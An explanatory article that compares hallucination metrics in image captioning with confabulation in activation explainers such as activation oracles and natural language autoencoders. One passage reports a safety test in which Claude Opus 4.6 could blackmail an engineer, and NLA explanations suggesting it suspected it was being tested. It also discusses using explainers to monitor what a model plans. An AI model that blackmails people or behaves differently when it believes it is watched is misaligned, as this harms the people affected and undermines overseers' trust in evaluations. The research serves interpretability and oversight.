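# What image captioning hallucination research teaches about confabulating activation explainers

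## How captioning models and activation explainers turn vectors into text

Vision-language models are language models that can take an image as input. Another network converts the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and the model uses these along with the text prompt to produce text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Activation explainers also turn vectors into text, but their vectors come from inside another language model, the target model, and their text is supposed to describe what those vectors represent.

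Captioning models and activation explainers can both produce fluent, on-topic sentences that nothing in the input supports. A caption might mention a bench when the photo has none, and an explanation might mention a chronicle that appears nowhere in the text the target model was processing. Captioning researchers call this hallucination and have measured it since at least 2018. Researchers in the much younger field of activation explainers usually call it confabulation. The two kinds of system are built very similarly, which is the first condition for findings about hallucination to apply to confabulation.

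### From an image to a caption

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each patch. The connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the text.

The connector works because a language model never operates on words directly. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding, and passes the sequence through dozens of layers before it puts out a probability for every possible next token. Any vector of the right length can go into that sequence, whether or not it stands for a word. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used about the simplest connector possible for their model LLaVA: a single matrix. If Z holds the patch vectors from the encoder and W is the trained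 matrix, then

H = W · Z

gives a row of "visual tokens" H with the same dimension as word embeddings. The language model takes in H along with the embedded question and produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the question and the part of the answer already written, so late in a long caption a good deal of the input is the model's own text.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. Then they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions or instructions paired with suitable responses. The responses came from a text-only version of GPT-4, which was given human captions and the coordinates of labelled boxes instead of the pictures.

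*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a more elaborate connector called the Q-Former, short for Querying Transformer. It is a small network of 188 million parameters built around 32 learned vectors, the queries, which are the same for every image. Each query draws on the patch vectors through cross-attention, a weighted mixing that favors patches matching the query. With one common encoder, the Q-Former reduces 257 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer then resizes these vectors to match the word embeddings, and they go in front of the text prompt. The bottleneck is deliberate. Li and colleagues trained the queries to pick up the visual information most relevant to text, so that the language model would have less to sort through. However, the language model cannot recover whatever the queries leave out.

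Both designs are still in use. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) reports that the field has converged on them, and notes that simple projections can match or beat query-based connectors trained on far more data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder directly to the language model's hidden states in its first three layers. Activation oracles, described below, receive their input in nearly the same way.

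Only a small part of such a system needs to learn anything about images. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026) joined a frozen vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a 50-million-parameter connector between them. The combined system got 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a hard set of multiple-choice questions about images. When they asked the same questions without the images, a control called a blind baseline, GLM-5.2 still got 42.3%, while random guessing would give 12.2%. So most of the system's advantage over chance came from the wording of the questions and from general knowledge. The model's tendency to write what is likely, regardless of what the image vectors contain, is called its language prior. It can produce both good and bad guesses, and the model writes both with the same confidence.

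### From an activation to an explanation

An activation is the vector that a language model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a text, called the source text. The vector usually contains thousands of numbers, none of them labeled. Because each layer lets a token draw on the tokens before it, an activation near the end of a paragraph can carry information about the whole paragraph, mixed with whatever the model has computed to predict the next word.

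To explain an activation, a researcher runs the target model on the source text and records the activation at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then prompts a second language model, the decoder, inserting the activation at a placeholder token in the prompt, and the decoder writes an explanation. The decoder never receives the source text, just as the language model in a captioning system never receives the pixels. The lower layers of the target model correspond to the vision encoder.

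Patchscopes and SelfIE, the earliest of these methods, involve no training. They insert the activation into a frozen language model, which may be the target model itself, and prompt it for a description. This gives poor results. A model has had little training in reading a vector from its own middle layers where it would normally get a word. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reran a range of explainers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, with one question about the gist of each source text and one about a detail. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Patchscopes averaged 0.03 and SelfIE 0.12, while the earlier trained methods in the comparison scored between 0.42 and 0.49.

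Decoders can be trained on LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The difficulty is finding questions with known answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the solution. The researchers give the target model a system prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and record activations from the conversation. They then train the decoder on questions like "What is the assistant's tone?", whose correct answers they know from the system prompt.

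Karvonen and colleagues kept this dataset and added two more, for about a million training examples in all. One turns seven existing classification tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. The other trains the decoder to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. Any body of text can provide unlimited examples of this task. They call the trained decoder an activation oracle.

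An oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder per activation, then the question. The activation enters after the oracle's second layer, by addition:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's existing vector at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and the double bars mean a vector's length. Dividing v by its length keeps its direction but discards its original length. Multiplying by ‖h‖ then makes the added vector as long as h, so activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size, are all added at the same relative strength. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried that, the activations inside the oracle grew too large during training.

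Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor. Oracles can also do more than restate a text. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. From activations on prompts that did not contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival method that looks inside the model. Still, the researchers could check the answer to every training question against a text or a dataset label, while people most want to ask oracles questions that no text can answer.

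### Natural language autoencoders

Supervised explainers need known answers, which don't exist for most of what an activation might hold. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, avoids this problem by changing how explanations are judged. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the input is an activation and the code is a passage of English.

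A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation h, rescaled by a constant, replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor, which is cut off at the layer h came from, processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt. An affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector) turns its final activation into ĥ, a guess at h. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the map is used because a model that has just read a description of a text is in a different state from one that has just read the text. The map carries vectors from one region of the space to the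 other.

Training minimizes the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the mean of all the activations. The denominator is the error of a system that ignores its input and always guesses the mean. Such a system scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.50 and the NLA brought it down to 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The researchers scale every activation to length one beforehand, so the score reflects direction only.

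Two unmodified copies of the target model could not learn this task. The verbalizer had not been trained on inputs with a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, recorded the activation of the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the starting data contains Claude's guesses. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This supervised stage alone typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

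The verbalizer was then trained with reinforcement learning, because its output is sampled text and the reconstruction error cannot pass back through it as in ordinary training. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. The smaller the error, the higher the reward, and the verbalizer shifts toward the explanations that earn more reward than the others in their group. The reconstructor trains on the same batch by plain regression. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) states the general principle that training favors an explanation when the reconstructor can use it to reduce the error. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) keeps the verbalizer close to the style it had after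 supervised training. The NLAs for three Claude models ended up with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. This training takes a lot of compute. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

A captioning model normally trains on text that a person or another model wrote about each image. After its initial supervised training, a verbalizer has no reference text and learns only from its partner's score. No term in its loss measures whether the text is true or even readable.

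### Captioning connectors inside explainers

Oracles and NLAs work without a connector because the decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model, and the two have similar internal vectors. A decoder from another model family lacks this similarity, so researchers have borrowed connectors from captioning. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests the two standard types, a small multilayer network like those in later versions of LLaVA and a Q-Former like the one in BLIP-2. Both turn a single activation into a series of "soft tokens" placed before the prompt. Training also follows LLaVA's order. The connector first trains alone, with the decoder frozen, to reproduce the source text from the activation. Then the connector and decoder train together on questions and answers. The best Q-Former variant reached a slightly lower validation loss than the best multilayer network, with less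 than a third of the connector parameters.

The experiments also show that tuning the decoder mainly improved how it handled the task, while the connector supplied the facts specific to the input. A well-tuned decoder behind a weak connector would presumably confabulate, giving answers with the right form but the wrong content.

Zhao and colleagues also use a Q-Former, but theirs expands its input, whereas BLIP-2's condenses 257 vectors into 32. The explainer's 64 queries turn one activation into 64 soft tokens. This makes the activation's contents easier for the decoder to use but cannot add information, so the decoder has to get every name and number in a source text of up to 64 tokens from that one vector or from its own prior.

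*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) runs the same ordinary text through the target model and the decoder, pairs the two models' vectors for each token, and fits an affine map from one set to the other. This step requires no written explanations. A captioning system can't learn from such pairs because its image encoder and language model never process the same token.

| System | What enters | Connector | Where it goes in the decoder |
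|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Grid of patch vectors | One matrix | Among the token embeddings |
| BLIP-2 | Grid of patch vectors | Q-Former, 32 queries | In front of the text embeddings |
| Qwen3-VL | Grid of patch vectors | Two-layer network | Among the embeddings, plus additions in the first three layers |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations | None, only rescaling | Added after the second layer |
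| NLA verbalizer | One activation | None, only rescaling | In place of one token's embedding |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | One activation | Multilayer network or Q-Former | In front of the text embeddings |

### An invented bench and an invented chronicle

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) opens with a photo of a woman on the phone. One captioning model of the time produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but the photo contains no bench. Another model produced the same caption and correctly left out the bench. Benches are found in other photos of people making calls outdoors, and the paper describes hallucinated objects in general as ones that may appear in the given context.

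Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a close counterpart when they ran an NLA on a text about Korean historical records. The explanation had the subject right, down to the Joseon dynasty, but it also described the text as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the dynasty's official annals. An essay on the subject might well cite the annals, but this text didn't. As with the bench, the invented detail is something that usually accompanies what is really there.

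Some invented details fit the prompt less well. Anthropic's announcement of its method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), shows an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt containing only a couplet about a carrot and a hungry rabbit. An explainer can also avoid error by staying vague. Zhao and colleagues imagine a source text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards that gives the date and the host's name. An explainer might produce "an award ceremony was held", which is true but nearly useless, or a fuller sentence that names the wrong host.

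### Three kinds of claim

Anyone with the photo can see that it has no bench, and anyone with the Korean text can likewise search it for the chronicle. But the comparison with captioning begins to fail because people use activation explainers to learn what the target model has made of a text, not what the text says, which they can already read.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes three kinds of claims about an activation. A claim can be about the source text (e.g. the passage cites a certain chronicle), what the activation encodes (e.g. this vector represents the user as a Russian speaker), or the target model's processing as a whole, including what the model plans or intends (e.g. it means to end the next line with "rabbit"). Reading the source text settles only the first kind. Denamganaï adds that claims about processing are of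 most interest for monitoring AI systems.

The main difference from captioning is that an explanation describes the vector itself, while a caption describes the image that was encoded. In captioning, the encoder's vectors only carry the image to the language model. In activation explanation, the source text is only where the vector came from, so checking an explanation against that text is a substitute for what one would ideally do, which is check it against the vector.

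Checking an explanation against the source text can make an accurate explanation look wrong or a wrong one look accurate. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's explanations presented the user as a native Russian speaker well before anything in the message hinted at it. The text didn't support this, but the explanations seem to have described the model's state accurately, because the researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. Anthropic's summary of the work on activation oracles describes how the opposite could happen. A target model may have registered several facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess people's backgrounds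 could combine them itself. Its answer would then be right about the user but wrong about the activation, and comparing it with the text wouldn't expose the error.

Researchers can indirectly test claims about a model's inner state. During a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though no such suspicion appeared in the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot observe whether Claude held that belief. Instead, they checked whether the frequency of such explanations changed as expected when they compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and pushed the model's activations toward or away from awareness of testing. It generally did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same changes would have occurred if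 the activations encoded only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark. They seem to be right. The experiments are good evidence that the explanations track something that differs between tests and real use, but they leave open whether "belief" is the right word for it.

Captions rarely need such indirect checks because people can look at the picture again. For activation explanations, researchers have mostly measured claims they can check directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their findings on confabulation cover claims about the input text, not claims about the model's cognition. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its announcement, noting that invented details about the text are easy to catch, but that explainers could also invent claims about internal reasoning, which are harder to detect.

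## Measuring invented objects in captions

An invented bench in one caption is easy to spot by looking at the photo, but building a reliable score from thousands of such checks has been harder. Captioning researchers have relied mainly on two tests, CHAIR (2018) and POPE (2023), and both had faults serious enough to change which models looked best. Most of these faults come from how researchers count errors and have little to do with images, so they could easily reappear in tests of activation explainers.

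### Counting objects with CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in the paper with the bench photo. It has two versions, one per object mentioned and one per caption:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Both measures require a record of what each image contains. Rohrbach and colleagues used MSCOCO, a collection of photos that annotators had captioned and marked with outlines of 80 kinds of objects. A program turns each word of a generated caption into the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. Special rules keep "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. Using either source alone made the hallucination rate too high, because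 people leave many objects out of their captions, and the outlines cover dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call "tables".

Here is how the scores work for three short captions:

| Caption | Listed objects in the photo | Objects mentioned | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talks on a cell phone on a bench. | person, cell phone | 3 | 1 (bench) |
| Two cats lie on a bed. | cat, bed | 2 | 0 |
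| A dog sits on a chair under an umbrella. | dog | 3 | 2 (chair, umbrella) |

Three of the eight mentions are false, so CHAIRᵢ is 37.5%. Two of the three captions contain an invented object, so CHAIRₛ is 67%. The dog caption has two errors and the phone caption has one, but each caption counts once toward CHAIRₛ.

### Captioners trained on CIDEr

In 2018, researchers usually judged a caption by comparing it with human-written captions of the same image. CIDEr, a standard score, measures how much the wording overlaps and gives more weight to rarer phrases. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioners with better standard scores generally hallucinated less, but not always. Neural Baby Talk, the model that invented the bench, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model with ordinary training, at 7.4% of captions. Another model hallucinated in 8.3% of captions despite a much higher CIDEr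 score, 113.7 compared with Neural Baby Talk's 105.1.

They also compared two ways of training the same five models. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next word of human captions. Self-critical training, a form of reinforcement learning, uses the CIDEr score as the reward.

| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | CHAIRₛ, ordinary training | CHAIRₛ, trained on CIDEr |
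|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr scores rose for all five models, but hallucination fell in only one. Hallucination rose in the three best captioners, and in TopDown it rose by more than half. A higher CIDEr score is therefore no evidence that a model invents fewer objects, although training on CIDEr doesn't always make it invent more.

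The likely reason is that CIDEr rewards every matching phrase and penalizes one wrong noun only slightly. Rohrbach and colleagues blocked TopDown from writing the names of absent objects. For a photo of a bed, the original caption, "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", scored 69.7 on CIDEr. The replacement didn't mention a cat but scored only 52.5. A model trained to write captions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones scored much lower on CIDEr than its ordinary counterpart (79.3 against 100.4), but hallucinated in fewer captions (8.2% against 10.7%).

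People's ratings suggest that CHAIR measures something the older scores miss, though the effect is modest. CIDEr alone correlated at 0.28 with how much people liked a caption, and adding CHAIRₛ raised the correlation to 0.32.

### Yes-or-no questions about objects

By 2023, vision-language models were writing whole paragraphs, and CHAIR worked less well on them. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA to "Generate a short caption of the image" and found an invented object in 32.7% of captions. When they asked it to "Provide a brief description of the given image", 62.7% of captions had one, and the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words. Some models' rankings also changed with the prompt.

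Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), does without captions. It uses 500 MSCOCO images and asks six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six objects are present and three are absent. POPE has three versions, which differ only in the absent objects:

- Random: any listed objects that the image lacks.
- Popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
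- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear alongside what is in the image, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop.

The popular and adversarial versions are harder because models tend to invent common objects and objects that often appear alongside those in the image. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the 2023 test, was 88.7% accurate on the random version, 81.4% on the popular and 74.4% on the adversarial.

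Several of the others answered "yes" to almost everything. On the adversarial questions, MultiModal-GPT did so every time and LLaVA 99.1% of the time. Their accuracy was about 50%, which at least looks bad. However, POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so

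F1 = 2 · (1/2) · 1 / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3

or about 67%, without using the image at all.

Accuracy can mislead as well, unless the share of "yes" answers stands next to it. Write a for accuracy and y for the share of "yes" answers. Because exactly half of the objects are present,

"yes" rate for present objects = a + y − 1/2

"yes" rate for absent objects = y − a + 1/2

Only the second rate measures hallucination. The table applies these formulas to published results, including two from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025).

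| Model and POPE version | Accuracy | Share of "yes" | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT, adversarial | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 74.4% | 69.0% | 93.3% | 44.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with contrastive decoding, random | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |

InstructBLIP reached 74% accuracy even though it confirmed nearly half of the absent objects. The last two rows show a more troubling result. Contrastive decoding, which is supposed to reduce hallucination, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.5 points but made it confirm absent objects almost four times as often. LLaVA-1.5 had been answering "no" too readily, so any push toward "yes" would have helped its score. On an adversarial set built from other images, where the model already leaned toward "yes", the same method lowered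 accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Li and colleagues argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 score barely changed across four wordings of the question. But LLaVA was the wrong model for this test, because its scores were all between 66.7% and 68.7%, about what constant "yes" answers produce under any wording. The evidence that POPE answers match what models write in captions is stronger. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned only five of 1,445.

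### Errors in the answer key

CHAIR and POPE both depend on the MSCOCO annotations, which contain mistakes. In *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people re-examined all 500 POPE images and reached a consensus on each answer. Among the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" questions. The original annotators had, for example, mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and overlooked people behind glass. Other questions were ambiguous because the answer depends on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

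Most of the mistakes were false "yes" labels, so the original labels favored models that tend to answer "yes". Averaged over the three versions of POPE, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO answered "yes" for 311 of 1,500 absent objects and PaliGemma2-10B for only 43, yet InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had the higher F1 score, 88.8% to 86.6%. On the corrected labels, PaliGemma2-10B scored higher, 92.0% to 88.2%. InternVL2.5-26B, which ranked first on the original labels, dropped to tenth of 17 models.

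Label errors also matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image and examines others more closely. On POPE, 234 of the single-view answers were marked wrong under the original labels. With corrected labels, 137 of those were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. The system had accepted these answers without a closer look, so label errors probably account for a larger share of them than of its apparent mistakes in general. Even so, the original labels would be a poor guide to how often such a system hallucinates.

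POPE is still too easy for many models, even with better labels. Neuhaus and Hein note that many now get more than 90% right on both present and absent objects. They recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B, which has the same design but uses more difficult absent objects.

### Beyond a list of 80 objects

CHAIR can't detect an invented object that isn't on its list. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit by having a language model pick out the objects in a caption. It then matches these by meaning to objects named in human captions or found by an object detector. An object with no close match is probably a hallucination. ALOHa correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on MSCOCO images, and 30.8% more on nocaps, a dataset with many objects that aren't on CHAIR's list.

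Captions can also get colors, numbers and positions wrong, so some newer measures check whole statements. FaithScore, which *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites as an early example, splits a response into single facts and verifies each one. A statement that passes such a check is a supported claim. Activation explanations can be checked for supported claims in the same way, with the source text in place of the image.

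It is hard to say exactly how much CHAIR misses. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human counts of the errors in four models' responses to 50 images. CHAIRᵢ had almost no correlation with the human count for two models and a negative correlation for the other two (−0.29 and −0.32). This is partly because CHAIRᵢ is a rate and the human figure is a total. For LLaVA-1.5, using CHAIR's raw count instead raised the correlation from about 0.04 to 0.32. The sample is also small, and the paper's own score had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.33 with the human count. The experiment gives good reason to distrust CHAIR on long responses, but it doesn't establish a reliable replacement.

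A more basic problem is that a caption can mention an object without claiming it is there, like the people in "a bench for people to sit on" or the cars in "no cars are visible". *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) collected thousands of such mentions from five models and found that CHAIR counts about half of them as hallucinations. THRONE, a newer measure that uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies each object, also counts about half.

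These false alarms mattered less when models hallucinated a lot. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5.0% of object mentions don't claim that the object is present, and 6.6% of the remaining mentions are hallucinations. If CHAIR flags half of the first group, false alarms make up roughly 2.5% of all mentions, compared with about 6.3% for real hallucinations. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model could therefore improve its score by hedging less. That would be bad to encourage, since "possibly a remote control" is more honest than "a remote control" when the model can't identify the object.

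### Coverage and hallucination

Neither CHAIR score penalizes a caption for leaving things out. If the captioner in the earlier example had written only "A dog sits" for the third photo, CHAIRᵢ would have dropped from 37.5% to 17%. If it had written "An outdoor scene" for every photo, CHAIRₛ would have been a perfect 0%.

Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear link between caption length and hallucination in 2018, but their models wrote single sentences of about nine words. With longer captions, some of the apparent progress against hallucination comes from writing less. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) presents a method that lowers CHAIR but also cuts the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words. Object recall, the share of present objects that the captions mention, fell from 0.78 to 0.70. That loss is small for half the words, so much of the missing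 text can't have been naming new objects. According to *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025), stopping a response early can lower CHAIR substantially, so comparisons that leave out recall and length are unfair. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) finds that most of the methods it compares gained precision by giving up recall.

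Dividing errors by caption length can reverse a result. *EVA-Cap* (2026), a study of video captions, added a reward for precision to one for recall. Captions got shorter and the hallucination rate fell from 17.7 to 16.2, but the miss rate rose from 19.0 to 20.9. Hallucinations per 1,000 tokens rose slightly, from 8.1 to 8.9.

Later tests therefore measure coverage as well. According to *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026), AMBER reports COVER, the share of the image's objects that the response mentions, alongside a CHAIR score and the share of responses with any hallucination. VALOR similarly pairs the share of mentioned objects that exist with the share of existing objects that the model mentions. Coverage alone would be just as misleading as CHAIR alone. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against using a coverage check as a hallucination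 score, since wordy models would look more truthful merely by mentioning more.

When Li, Wang and colleagues questioned three models over many turns instead of asking for one caption, coverage on VALOR rose from 27% to 63%. The share of mentioned objects that didn't exist rose too, from 10% to 22%. That share was 24% without the trick questions about absent objects, so those questions don't explain the increase.

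However, more coverage doesn't have to mean more hallucination. The method in *Attention Reallocation* (2025) has an adjustable setting that trades one against the other, so it can be compared with other methods at equal F1. In that comparison, it lowered CHAIRₛ for Qwen2-VL from 30.0% to 21.0%, which is much more convincing than a lower CHAIR score alone. The right balance also depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that covered more and others preferred captions that were correct.

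### How recent models do

The 2018 and 2023 scores are now out of date. Hsu and colleagues had five models describe MSCOCO photos in detail and found that 28.2% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were absent. For four newer open models, the figure was between 5.7% and 8.9%. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check captions sentence by sentence, who found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 26.6% of those from ShareGPT, an older captioner. For many models, the most common errors were wrong attributes such as color or texture, which CHAIR doesn't measure.

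A low error rate per sentence still adds up in a long caption, and everyday photos are easier to caption accurately than other kinds of images. Wang and colleagues hired annotators to correct long captions that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for 1,000 images of five kinds. The last column below gives the number of errors divided by the total number of words.

| Images | Average words per caption | Captions with an error | Errors per 1,000 words |
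|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photos | 148 | 26% | 2.3 |
| Charts | 197 | 41% | 4.9 |
| Screenshots | 196 | 68% | 7.0 |
| Film frames | 214 | 88% | 14.3 |
| Posters | 257 | 90% | 11.2 |

Length explains only a little of the difference, since the error rate per word is about six times as high for film frames as for nature photos. The kind of error also varies, with Gemini mostly misreading text in charts and screenshots, and mostly getting spatial relations wrong in film frames and posters. A test that used only everyday photos and a list of objects would miss nearly all of this.

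Strong models also still hallucinate when asked directly about objects. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports hallucination rates on object-existence questions of 14.5% for GPT-5.2 and 22.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a lower rate, 9.5%, so more capable models aren't necessarily more reliable on such questions. Questions about several images are harder still. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 64.4%.

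## Measuring false claims in activation explanations

The source text behind an activation is always available, because the target model had to process it. In most studies, a judge model, usually a general-purpose language model, breaks the explanation into claims and checks each one against the text, much as FaithScore checks captions against images.

So far, most of the specific claims that explainers generate about a text are false. The exact rate depends on which statements count as claims, and a low rate can simply mean that the explanations contain little specific detail.

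### Themes and details in NLA explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, including the one about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the verifiable claims from each explanation, then judged how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it. Some claims were about the theme, such as the text being about records of the Joseon dynasty. Others named an entity, such as a historical figure called Jungjong. The most specific gave details, such as supposed quotations. The text supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details.

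Most of the false claims were still related to the text, as the dynasty's annals were. In POPE's terms, they are more like adversarial objects than random ones. This makes them harder to notice for a reader who has only the explanation, but it also means the reader can usually trust the topic even when the names are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes, and they trust a specific claim more if it recurs at several token positions.

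They also measured false claims at different points in training and found that the rate stayed roughly flat, although the explanations became more informative on other tests. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports a worse trend from NLAs retrained on three open models. In the later part of training, its two measures of false content averaged up to 11 percentage points higher than after the initial supervised stage. The studies used different target models, judges and definitions of a false claim, so both results could be right. Neither suggests that more training of the same kind will eliminate false claims.

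### Which statements count

The same study sorts claims into three groups. A supported claim is stated in the source text or follows from it, a contradicted claim is incompatible with it, and an unsupported claim is neither. The judge has to quote the passage that supports or contradicts a claim. In one example, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation calls him Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell, so both names are contradicted. If the explanation had added his birthplace, that claim would have been unsupported, even if the birthplace was correct.

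The study computes two scores from these labels. Assertion risk is the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported, and confabulated token coverage is the share of the explanation's tokens that those claims take up. The table shows both scores for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The last column comes from a separate test in which a judge saw only the explanation and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

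| Target model | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

An explanation can be mostly false and still identify its text almost perfectly among ten candidates. Getting the theme right is probably often enough. CHAIRₛ measures the share of captions with at least one invented object. An equivalent for explanations, the share with at least one false claim, would give almost no information about these NLAs, because three in four of their claims are false and nearly every explanation must contain one.

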